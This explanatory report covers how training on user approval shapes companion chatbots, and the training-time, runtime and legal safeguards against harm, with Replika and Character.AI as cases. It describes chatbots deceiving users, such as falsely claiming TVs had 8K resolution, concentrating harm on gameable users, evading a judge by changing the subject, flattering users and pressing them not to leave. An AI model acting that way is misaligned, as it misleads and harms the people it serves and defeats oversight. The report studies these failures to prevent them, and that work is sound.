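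Rianlan's statement is a good reason to ask whether training for engagement contributed to Eliza's replies, but doesn't show that it did. The reports don't describe how anyone rated those replies or how Chai's system chose them. The base model might have gone along with Pierre's beliefs without any feedback training. The persona could also have contributed, since users had written several of the app's Eliza characters. Six weeks of increasingly desperate messages would also have affected the context of every reply.

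Chai could investigate some of this by running the same conversations with and without the reward model and comparing the replies. If the reward model repeatedly selected harmful replies over safer candidates, the training signal contributed to what Eliza wrote. That wouldn't establish why Pierre died, since he was in distress before he used the app and nobody can know what he would have done without it.

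## Safeguards in training

If Chai had found that its reward model was selecting harmful replies, it could have changed the conversations it trained on, the reward, the model's internal activations or its rule for releasing new versions. These safeguards address different failures. Deleting abusive conversations from the training data doesn't help much if abusive replies still earn high rewards, and a better reward may not stop a persona from drifting during a long conversation.

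### Screening the training data

The simplest safeguard is to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Meta does this for its AI characters, but Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot can still learn harmful habits from borderline conversations that a filter lets through. At Meta, Nie and colleagues also filter out pairs of replies that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to prefer a reply just because it is longer. They also check whether features such as the phrase "I feel like" are more common in preferred replies than in rejected ones. A developer of companion chatbots could count sexual remarks or attempts to delay a goodbye in the same way, but would have to think of each feature in advance.

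A persona vector can detect a trait without a list of phrases. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, explain how to compute one. A language model answers a set of questions with instructions to be sycophantic, for example, and again with instructions to be the opposite. A second model checks that the answers fit the instructions. The researchers then run the model they want to study on both sets of answers and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Subtracting one average from the other gives the vector:

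$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{opposite}}$$

A reply's projection onto this vector measures how strongly the trait appears in the model's activations. To predict what a training example would teach the model, the developer compares the reply in the data, $y$, with the reply $y'$ that the model would already give to the same prompt $x$:

$$s = v \cdot [a(x,y) - a(x,y')]$$

Here $a$ is the average activation over a reply. Suppose a gushing reply that users upvoted has a projection of 5, but the model's own reply would have had a projection of 4.5. The score is only 0.5, because the model has little left to learn. A milder compliment with a projection of 3 gets a higher score, 3, if the model's own reply would have had a projection of 0.

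*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of screening on two small models. Half of each training set was bad examples, such as wrong medical advice. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining usually made the models less "evil", the main trait measured, and the results for sycophancy were largely similar. The method worked less well when the bad examples were unlike the test questions. A simpler version that uses only $y$ sometimes failed completely on arithmetic mistakes.

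The simpler version of the filter did well on real conversations with an assistant. Training on all the conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the filter rated safest raised the instruction score just as much, with an "evil" score of 0.8. The filter took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for an established method that estimates each example's effect on the model's weights. But training on the full dataset did little harm to begin with, so this result can't show whether the filter would prevent a serious failure.

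A developer using persona vectors has to choose which traits to check in advance. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on two sets of answers asserting the same 12 false facts. The first set came from a model instructed to assert the false fact, and the second from a model given a coherent story in which the fact was true. For 11 of the 12 facts, training on the first set led to more misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Yet the two sets scored about the same on all eight persona vectors the team tried. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the examples, although it caught most of the openly harmful medical and financial advice in other datasets.

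The result involved facts, not flirtation or flattery, but it is a reason not to treat a screen that finds nothing as proof that the data is safe. A vector for flirtation would also have a more basic limitation in a companion app, because it could detect flirtatious replies but not whether the user had wanted them.

The same measurement might help show whether votes or earlier training made a chatbot sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) projects the data from every stage of training onto a sycophancy vector to see which stage's data activates it most. The paper treats a high projection as only suggestive, so a developer would still need to retrain without the suspected data to establish the cause.

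### A safety floor instead of a weight

Developers who want a chatbot to be helpful, safe and popular often add up a score for each. With the weights from Meta's experiment on love reactions, 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, two invented replies would score as follows:

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Approval | Total with approval weight 0.1 | Total with approval weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
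| Reply A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Reply B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Reply B is less helpful and less safe, but it scores higher overall once the weight on approval exceeds about 0.29, because in a weighted sum enough approval can make up for any lack of safety. Requiring a safety score of at least 0.8 excludes B at any weight.

The floor works only when the safety score is accurate. If the safety model mistakenly gives B a score of 0.8, B passes and wins by 0.96 to 0.89. Training also makes such mistakes more common, because it favours popular replies that just clear the floor. For example, the booking chatbot learned to change the subject, and the judge didn't recognise those replies as deceptive.

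In best-of-N selection, a floor is easy to apply. The app discards every candidate below it and falls back on a prewritten reply if none remain. In reinforcement learning it's harder, because the developer can't check every reply the model might ever write. *Safe RLHF* (2023) therefore limits the average harm. It trains a reward model $r$ on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model $c$ on judgements of harmfulness, then looks for the model that maximises

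$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the highest average cost the developer will accept. During training, the method subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward. It raises the multiple when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. At any moment this is still a weighted sum, but the limit determines the weight, so a developer who makes approval more valuable doesn't automatically make safety less important.

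Later work tries to make the limit more reliable. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the adjustable multiple doesn't guarantee a model that is both safe and as helpful as possible. It replaces the multiple with a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost is over the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims to train a model that stays within the limit with a stated probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the model generates a reply, without changing its weights. All three methods still depend on how the cost model measures harm.

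A limit on the average rate of harmful replies is also a poor defence against targeting. Suppose the developer accepts harmful replies 1% of the time, and 2% of users are gameable. A chatbot that harms half of the gameable users and nobody else meets the limit exactly. Training would even tend towards this result, because a chatbot allowed a fixed amount of harm earns the most approval by concentrating it on the users who reward harmful replies most. The developer could set a separate limit for each vulnerable group, but would need to know who is in each group.

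Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction for sycophancy. When a user has a false belief, the developer subtracts just enough from the reward of agreeing replies to stop training from making them more common. In the earlier bad-poem example, where training with $\beta = 0.5$ raised the share of praise from 50% to 85%, subtracting about 0.88 points from the reward of every reply that praised the poem would keep that share at 50%. Shapira and colleagues show that this correction prevents the increase with the smallest possible change to the trained model, and cite an experiment in which subtracting a signal for agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

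The correction only stops sycophancy from growing, so half the replies would still praise a bad poem. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement. Developers can build one for factual questions, but a detector that penalised every reply taking the user's side in a family argument would also penalise replies that were right to take it.

### Asking for the judgement later

Another approach aims to improve the approval signal by asking people to judge a reply after they learn its outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested this with chatbots acting as shop assistants. In a typical task, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution and had to ask the chatbot about three options, because only the chatbot could see their features. A larger language model played the customers and judged the conversations. In the ordinary version it judged them right after deciding what to buy, while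 in the hindsight version it first learned whether the purchase met its needs.

The team scored each customer's outcome as −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on whether the customer could have found one for less. As training on immediate judgements continued, simulated customers became more satisfied while their purchases got worse, until the average score was negative. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training with hindsight improved both satisfaction and purchases.

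The researchers then had 200 people try the two kinds of chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy a product, and again after buyers learned whether it was suitable. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
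| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on first ratings couldn't have distinguished the chatbots, even though one left people far worse off. The differences in outcome are large enough to be convincing for this task. But the study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and people chose from a few fixed questions and received prewritten answers, which is very different from an open conversation with a companion chatbot.

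Hindsight helps with shopping advice because the chatbot can change what a customer believes about a television's resolution but not the resolution itself. Liang and colleagues argue that even a simulated outcome removes much of the incentive to deceive, provided the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user. That condition is harder to meet for a companion chatbot, because whether a user's sister forgives her depends partly on what the chatbot persuades the user to say. If a language model simulated the next month, the result would also reflect the model's assumptions about families, and training would pass those on to the chatbot.

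The developer of a companion chatbot could instead ask real users to rate a conversation a week or a month later. Some won't answer, and others may still believe a falsehood that the chatbot confirmed. Delayed ratings are therefore most useful for advice whose consequences the user will notice, such as advice about sending a message or spending money.

Return visits don't measure users' welfare, although the app records them automatically and they come later than a thumbs up. People may return because the chatbot helped them, because they have formed a habit, or because they have fewer friends to talk to than before. In Kirk's four-week trial, the relationship-seeking chatbots made people want future AI companionship more but didn't improve their emotional health.

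A helpful chatbot can have lower retention than a useless one. Suppose two hypothetical chatbots each start with 100 lonely users. The first helps 40 of them make friends, and 30 of those 40 no longer need the app. Half of the other 60 also leave, so 40 users remain. The second chatbot helps nobody and keeps 50 users. A developer who selected for retention would choose the second.

### Training against a trait

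Persona vectors can also change what a model learns from bad data. In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Fine-tuning changes the weights to make the training replies more likely. If those replies flatter users and the added vector already makes the model do so, fine-tuning needs to change the weights less in that direction. Grant and colleagues found that the vector could even reverse the direction in which training shifted the trait, though they don't think this fully explains the effect.

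In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to each training example telling the model to show the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant almost completely prevented three harmful datasets from making it misbehave more generally.

Grant and colleagues compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting on a small model. Fine-tuning on severely harmful replies gave the model an "evil" score of about 92 out of 100. Preventative steering reduced that to 33, and inoculation with three alternating prompts reduced it to 32. Using one fixed prompt for each training run worked better. On data meant to teach sycophancy, it held the score to an average of 5.6, compared with 41 for the alternating prompts and 94 without protection. But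 when a model already had the trait, prompts were much less effective than steering at changing it.

Both methods also interfered with harmless learning. When the researchers wrote all the harmful replies in capital letters, an unprotected model used capitals for 99% of its text. Either method, at the strengths that gave scores of 32 and 33, reduced this to between 50% and 55%. Stronger settings prevented nearly all of the "evil" but also blocked the capitals. Similarly, a companion chatbot trained with these methods might learn less flattery from upvoted replies but also less of the humour that users liked.

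Preventative steering may also make models less safe. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, used the method while fine-tuning three models on sycophantic data. Without steering, the models' sycophancy scores reached 89% or more. The strongest steering lowered them to 28%, 60% and 76%. In the model whose score fell most, the attack success rate on one safety benchmark rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests on another fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. The team ran each setting only once, so these small changes could be due to chance. On the largest model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

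These experiments used fine-tuning on example replies, as Luka did when it trained on upvoted ones. They provide less evidence about reinforcement learning.

### Keeping a persona stable

A chatbot that behaves well at the start of a conversation can drift later, without any change to its weights. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three open models. The researchers recorded each model's activations while it played 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and while it acted as an ordinary assistant. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gave a direction that measures how much a model is behaving like its usual assistant persona.

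The team then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or concerned the AI's own nature. The user's latest message predicted a model's position fairly well. Messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability tended to move it away from the assistant, a problem for companion apps, whose users often come for that kind of conversation.

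To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which changes the model's activations $h$ whenever their projection onto the axis $v$ falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h,v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the threshold is 10, the formula adds 3 along the axis to a projection of 7 and leaves a projection of 12 unchanged. The researchers set the threshold at a typical value for the assistant and applied it at several layers of the model.

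In two of the models, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% when prompts told them to play characters willing to help with harmful requests. It didn't reduce performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. There is less evidence that capping protects vulnerable users, only a few replayed conversations. In one, a simulated user in distress wanted to leave the world behind. The original model encouraged this, while the capped model treated it as a sign of danger and suggested contact with other people.

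Pulling a companion towards a standard assistant could remove the character users came for. Distance from the assistant isn't harmful in itself. When Lu and colleagues asked a model to play an angel or a demon, the two characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. A companion developer would probably need an axis based on safe and unsafe versions of the companion's own character, which Lu and colleagues didn't test.

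Reminding the model of its instructions is easier. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared several kinds of reminder in simulated conversations. Repeating the full persona description or asking the model to reflect on it slowed the decline in persona scores by 22% to 38%. An instruction about the specific behaviour that had slipped, given only when drift passed a threshold, slowed the decline by 87%. Even with the full description repeated at fixed points, the average score fell from 26.3 to 13.2.

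*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations and found drift in long coding sessions too. Compacting the conversation history to shorten the context didn't reliably reset the persona. Inserting a short exchange of about 78 tokens moved all the models back towards the usual assistant manner, including those that had hardly drifted. This suggests that a brief reset can work even after a long conversation, though coding sessions may not be a good guide to companionship.

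None of these methods can assess whether the persona is worth preserving. If user votes have trained a companion chatbot to be possessive, a method that stabilizes its persona will also keep it possessive.

### Testing a version before release

A release test has to be long enough for the failure to appear. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, a user who receives 50 replies has about a 40% chance of getting at least one harmful one. Drift makes later replies riskier than early ones, so testing one reply at a time could miss most of the harmful replies.

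*CompanionSafe* (2026) has one language model play a companion character and another play the user over several turns. A judge then labels the whole conversation safe or unsafe according to the companion's worst reply. This rule makes sense for threats or encouragement of self-harm, because a later apology doesn't undo them. For milder failures, such as one flattering remark, the developer would also want to know how often they happened.

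The judge needs testing as well. *AICompanionBench* (2026) provides real conversations between people and AI companions, labelled in nine categories of risk, to measure how well language models detect safety problems. It includes topics that the companion introduced and ones that the user introduced and the companion escalated. A developer needs to separate these because a companion that makes a sexual advance to someone practising her Spanish requires a different fix from one that goes too far in a role-play the user started.

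Tests should also cover vulnerable users separately. If a new version harms 1% of users who say they are lonely, a test with 300 such users would have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If lonely users are 2% of the total, a random sample would need about 15,000 people to include 300 of them. Simulated users make tests of this size practical, and matched pairs, like those used to test for targeting, can show whether the chatbot treats lonely users differently. The developer should run some tests with months of stored memories, since a companion chatbot may have much more information about a real user than about a new test account.

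The developer should compare each version with both the previous version and the original model, because small changes can add up, as they did in the example of boundary-crossing replies that stayed under Meta's 65% ceiling. The developer also needs an absolute limit in case the original was already unsafe.

Persona vectors can provide an early warning between releases. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) computes directions for seven traits, including sycophancy and honesty, from the model before fine-tuning, then measures every saved version along them. Because the directions stay fixed, gradual changes can become visible as they add up. A large shift would be a reason to test the model in more conversations, since a projection alone can't show whether users would come to harm.

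### What companion developers have reported

The evidence for constrained rewards, hindsight training, persona vectors and activation capping comes from research experiments, not companion products. Meta's reported safeguards for its characters are more conventional. They consist of the data filters, automated tests and red-teaming described earlier, along with fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour. Luka has reported fine-tuning Replika on answers its staff wrote. OpenAI's promise to block releases over behavioural problems applies to ChatGPT, which isn't mainly a companion.

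Meta has also compared the general abilities of the trained version 7 with those of the original Llama model. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a difficult mathematics test, down from 68.0%, and 79.5% on a test of general knowledge, down from 83.6%. Meta considered these drops acceptable for a social chatbot. Running both models through the same conversations with distressed or lonely users would show whether the persona had changed as much.

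Meta's seven-day A/B tests may be long enough to detect that users dislike a chatbot, but they are probably too short to detect growing attachment. In Kirk's trial, people's sadness at the end of conversations grew mostly in the fourth week.

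## Safeguards in the running app and in law

A developer who finds a failure after release may need weeks to retrain the model, and users keep talking to it in the meantime. A runtime filter is a classifier or rule that blocks or replaces messages while the app is running, without changing the model's weights, so it can take effect the same day. Meta's AI characters have one, and Replika combines several with replies its staff prepared in advance.

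### Filters and scripts

In its post on safety, Replika describes classifiers that sort every message, from the user or the chatbot, into one of five classes: safe, unsafe, romantic, insult or self-harm. The app uses the class, along with factors such as the user's relationship setting, to produce a suitable answer. When it detects self-harm, it stops generating text and retrieves a reply from a staff-curated set.

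Replika users can also press a "Get Help" button and choose from nine categories. "I am in crisis" brings up a hotline number and a warning that the app wasn't designed for health crises. The other categories, such as panic attacks and trouble sleeping, start scripts that therapists helped design. Staff also write scripts for sudden controversies while they work on a longer-term fix to the model.

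Scripts are safer than generated text in a crisis because staff can read every line beforehand, but the app has to recognise the crisis first. Suppose one message in 1,000 comes from someone in danger, and a classifier catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 messages, it catches 90 real cases, misses 10 and raises 999 false alarms, so only about one crisis script in 12 reaches a person in danger. Many of the others might go to people who were joking or grieving for a friend, so the script has to suit them too. Replika's post gives no error rates for its classifiers.

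Filters also work less well when the reward model gives high scores to the replies they are meant to block. In another invented case, 2% of a chatbot's candidate replies are unsafe and the filter misses 5% of those. An app that generates one reply at a time shows an unsafe one 0.1% of the time. An app that generates ten, filters them and picks the one with the highest reward score shows an unsafe one about 1% of the time, if the reward model always scores unsafe replies above safe ones. If training on votes then raises the share of unsafe candidates to 20%, the second app shows an unsafe reply 9.6% of the time, even though the filter is as accurate as before.

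Filtering also changes the feedback. Users can't downvote an insult they never see, so they vote only on the insults the filter missed. If the filter catches the cruel ones and misses the playful ones, users may upvote the playful ones, and the next reward model could learn that people like insults. The developer can prevent this by adding the blocked replies to the training data as bad examples.

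### Controls for the user

Replika already has most of the parts for a binding stop command, because the app could use its classifier to remove romantic replies before the user sees them. The filter would miss some, but the developer could make it stricter for anyone who has said stop, since blocking an innocent compliment does that user little harm.

A relationship setting needs the same enforcement. A model that is only instructed to act as the user's brother may still flirt, as one reviewer's Replika did.

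Letting users inspect a chatbot's memory can also protect them. Williams and colleagues' chatbot targeted users partly based on notes describing them as gullible or dependent, and a user who found such a note could delete it. This works only for notes the app displays. To clear the rest, a Replika user has to delete her whole account. A more precise reset could, for example, clear her sexual history with the chatbot but keep her daughter's name.

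Human reviewers can judge cases that a classifier handles poorly. Luka has said it uses reviewers to evaluate its model and develop its filters, which is different from having someone read a conversation while the user is in trouble. Live review would be expensive and intrusive. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, an app with 10 million messages a day would send nearly 100,000 harmless private messages to its staff each day.

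### An outside test of Replika's age checks

*Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), an urgent order from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, found that Replika asked new users for only a name, an email address and a gender, and didn't block users even when they said they were minors. Kuyda told The Cognitive Revolution that month that the app had always been age-gated. Luka later told the Garante the same about its mobile app, but the Garante kept to its finding.

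After the order, Luka added a date-of-birth check, a 24-hour wait for anyone who failed it, and software to detect minors from what they wrote. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) includes a technical test of all three:

- A child who had lied about her age to register could later enter her real date of birth in her profile and keep the account.
- Someone who failed the check could get around the wait by using a private browser window and another email address.
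- The language check reacted only when users stated unambiguously that they were under 18, and then asked them to confirm that they were over 18.

The test is good evidence that Replika wasn't strictly enforcing its age limit in April 2025, although the company claims in its safety post that it does. Researchers studying 29 people who used Replika as a romantic partner also found an underage user without looking for one. The youngest participant was 16, according to The Debrief's *she was and is pregnant with my babies*.

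The Garante also tried the button for reporting inappropriate conversations. It welcomed the button but couldn't determine what happened after a user pressed it. Luka had said it used such reports to improve its models, but nobody outside the company could verify that claim.

### February 2023

In early February 2023, users noticed that their Replikas, which had eagerly joined in sexual conversations before, now changed the subject. According to PC Gamer, Luka hadn't announced the change. Some users reported that the new filters also interrupted conversations that weren't erotic, and others thought their companions had become duller overall. Luka said it had found several bugs and fixed them quickly. It was also moving to a new conversation model, so the filters may not have caused everything that users noticed.

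On 2 February, the Garante issued an urgent order barring Luka from processing the data of users in Italy, with immediate effect. The Garante cited press tests of the app and reviews with complaints about sexual content. Luka responded by blocking the app in Italy. The order applied only in Italy and didn't require Luka to remove erotic role-play.

The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings* nevertheless describes a link between Italy's order and the filters as obvious, since other European authorities could have followed Italy and imposed large fines. Kuyda denied the link and said Luka had been working on the filters long before. In a letter to the Garante on 31 March, Luka listed its new restrictions on sexual conversations among the steps it had taken. The letter doesn't prove her wrong, because a company can present a change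 as compliance even if it had already planned it. Luka probably couldn't have built a worldwide filter from nothing in a day or two, but the order may have affected when it switched the filter on and how strict it was.

Kuyda gave The Cognitive Revolution two main reasons for the change. First, she said, generative models now wrote most of the replies, and Luka couldn't make unfiltered models safe for everyone. Second, users who wanted erotic content might become more vocal, push the product toward what they wanted and alienate the rest. She wanted to keep romance at the level of a PG-13 film. She said that nobody had pressured the company, that the change had reduced revenue slightly, and that an openly adult app could have earned tens of millions of dollars a month.

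Luka soon reversed part of the change. By the end of March, people who had been active on 1 February could have sexual conversations again, but new users couldn't. For Italy, the company proposed a free version and a paid romantic version, neither with sexual content. It argued that paying by card would add another check on age, though a teenager might borrow a parent's card.

In June 2023, the Garante agreed to suspend its order if Luka met six conditions, including better age checks and a clearer privacy policy. It continued its investigation, and in April 2025 it found that Luka had been breaking European data protection law in three ways on the day of the original order. Luka hadn't identified a legal basis for each use of people's data, had given users inadequate information, and had failed to check their ages. The decision came with the €5 million fine. Luka filed no defence after receiving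 formal notice of the charges, but it has since appealed against the decision.

### When the correction hurts

Travis Butterworth, whom Tong interviewed, had spent three years with a Replika he called Lily Rose. He started using the app when he was lonely during the pandemic, and their conversations went from friendly to romantic to erotic. For users like him, the filters changed someone they thought of as a partner. One user wrote on Replika's Reddit forum that the app had taught them to be vulnerable again and that Luka had "destroyed that vulnerability". A moderator there posted suicide prevention resources.

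Researchers have tried to measure the distress. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a Harvard Business School working paper, which found that mental health posts rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of the forum's posts after the update. This fivefold increase amounts to about one extra post in 200. It doesn't show how many people were distressed, because the most distressed may have posted repeatedly or not at all, and messages offering help could have added to the total.

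*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research that compared the reaction to Replika's change with the reaction to OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 with GPT-5. Both changes angered users, but Replika's users expressed more sadness and more often wrote that the companion's whole persona had gone. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to write about poor mental health. The same researchers asked Replika users to imagine losing various things. The users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, such as a favourite app or a car, and only a pet more than their companion. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed, which suggests that they didn't see the loss as simply a broken product. People can be wrong about how they would feel, but the forum posts are consistent with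 these answers.

Distress of this kind also occurs outside companion apps. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studies the #Keep4o campaign, in which ChatGPT users protested against the loss of GPT-4o. The protest shows that a developer may meet resistance when it replaces any model people are fond of. OpenAI had withdrawn a sycophantic update to GPT-4o after a few days in April 2025, but most of the campaigners were presumably attached to the ordinary version, so the protest isn't evidence that people missed the sycophancy.

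A late correction can therefore harm the people most attached to a persona. Luka considered limiting romance around 2018 but let it continue after hearing from users. Five years later, a restriction could hurt many more people. Kuyda also knew how users could react, because an earlier decision to remove profile pictures had caused an outcry that she called "insane".

Users' distress when a persona changes is a good reason to test personas early, but a poor reason to leave a harmful one alone. If such distress were always reason enough, a company could protect any persona from correction by training it to be loved. Luka also had a duty to the people Replika had harassed, including those who had already left and had no companion to lose.

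Luka's decision to restore erotic role-play only for existing users was a reasonable compromise on consent, since many of them had asked for it and new users hadn't, but exempting existing users from safety changes would be a bad general rule. If a persona encourages self-harm or makes people feel guilty about leaving, the users most attached to it may be in the greatest danger, and an exemption would leave them exposed. The developer could instead block the harmful behaviour at once and change the rest of the persona slowly, with notice and a chance to save conversations.

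Saving conversations doesn't always preserve a companion. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89 posts, with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies, on the Chinese social network RedNote after several platforms restricted or withdrew companions in 2026. Some users moved their companions to other services or rebuilt them on their own computers, which took equipment and skills that not everyone had. The study found that keeping the records didn't necessarily bring back shared memories or the familiar way of talking. The posts can't show how common this was, but they suggest that developers should try to preserve a companion's manner as well as its data.

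### Character.AI and its youngest users

Character.AI, which lets people create characters and talk to them, went further. In October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat, its main feature, for people under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day. It also introduced age checks and let teenagers keep using other features, such as making videos. Unlike Luka, it gave users several weeks' notice.

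The company was facing lawsuits from several families. In October 2024, Megan Garcia had sued it and Google in a federal court in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into a sexualised and dependent relationship, and that the company had knowingly designed a dangerous product. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Courts assume the alleged facts are true when making such a ruling, so it did not establish them.

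In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. The settlements ended these cases before a trial could establish what had caused the chatbots' replies, so the lawsuits are weak evidence about whether training on engagement contributed to them, even if all the families' allegations about the conversations are true.

Removing open-ended chat for teenagers protects them from all its failures, including those no filter would recognise. But this protection depends on accurate age checks, and the characters stay the same for adults, so users who turn 18 get personas the company had considered unsuitable for them the day before.

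### What the law reaches

Most of the rules for companion chatbots concern what users see and how old they are. Few affect what a developer rewards during training.

| Rule or inquiry | Outputs, disclosure and age | Training on users' feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's decisions on Replika | Age checks and a clear privacy policy | Requires a legal basis for using people's data, but doesn't restrict what training rewards |
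| California's SB 243 | Notice that the chatbot is an AI if users could be misled; a protocol for self-harm; extra protection for known minors | No direct rule |
| New York's companion law | A protocol for self-harm; regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human | No direct rule |
| US Federal Trade Commission's 2025 inquiry | Questions about testing, disclosure and children | Questions about making money from engagement, but no new duties |
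| China's Interim Measures | No virtual partners or relatives for minors; rules on notice, data copying and appeals | A ban on inducing emotional dependence could apply |

Italy's case comes closest to addressing the training data. In May 2023, Luka told the Garante that it developed its model using users' reactions, snippets of their conversations, and their answers when asked whether a conversation had left them happy, neutral or sad. Luka said that it anonymised this material and had a legitimate interest in using it. The Garante found no evidence that Luka had identified any legal basis for this before February 2023. It left the question of whether legitimate interest is a valid basis to a separate investigation.

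Even a ruling against Luka might not make the chatbot safer. If the company had to ask permission before training on users' reactions, people who enjoyed erotic role-play might agree more often than those who disliked it, and the votes would then represent the second group even less well than before. Data protection law gives people some valuable control over how their words are used, but a company can collect data lawfully and still reward the wrong replies.

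The Garante required Luka to seek more user feedback as one of its conditions in 2023. The company had to plan ways for users to mark replies as inappropriate and comment on a session, so that the chatbot wouldn't repeat inappropriate content. The condition treats a user's report as an instruction to stop, but the Garante's own test couldn't show that reports have that effect.

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. An operator that knows a user is a minor must by default remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a reminder at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, for adults as well. The state's attorney general enforces it.

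A break reminder every three hours would miss much heavy use, such as that of someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night. Even when a user did see the reminder, the chatbot could still beg them to stay, because neither law forbids guilt-tripping an adult who wants to leave. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed that clause. It would have addressed the training signal more directly than anything in the final law.

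In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they made money from engagement, produced replies to users' messages, and tested for harm. The companies included Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI but not Luka or Chai. The orders impose no safety rules because the commission issued them under its power to study an industry. The answers could still show how companies use ratings and session lengths, which outsiders have mostly had to infer.

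China's rules are broader. The Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which five government bodies published in April 2026, have applied since 15 July. According to Yuan and colleagues, the rules cover services that simulate a human personality to provide sustained emotional interaction. The ban on inducing emotional dependence could apply to a reward model that favours clingy replies, even if no single reply breaks a content rule. But the regulator would have to distinguish dependence the company caused from loneliness the user already had, and Kirk's four-week trial shows how hard that is even with random assignment and more than 2,000 people.

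Some platforms complied by retiring the companions that users had created, while others made adjustments and kept operating. Some users took this as evidence that the withdrawals had been unnecessary, and others replied that the services had different functions and safeguards. Yuan and colleagues don't claim that the Measures caused any particular platform's decision. But if companies respond to a rule against dependence by withdrawing companions, much of the harm will fall on people who are already dependent. The Measures do require notice before a service ends, which Replika's users didn't get in 2023.

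A regulator could influence training without choosing the reward. It could require companies to record which user signals they train on, and to test each new version before release with the same set of messages containing goodbyes, refusals and disclosures of distress. If a version pressed departing users to stay more than the last one had, the company would have to explain why or hold it back. Inspectors could check the replies without access to the model's weights, though they would need to change the test messages regularly so that companies couldn't train their chatbots to pass.
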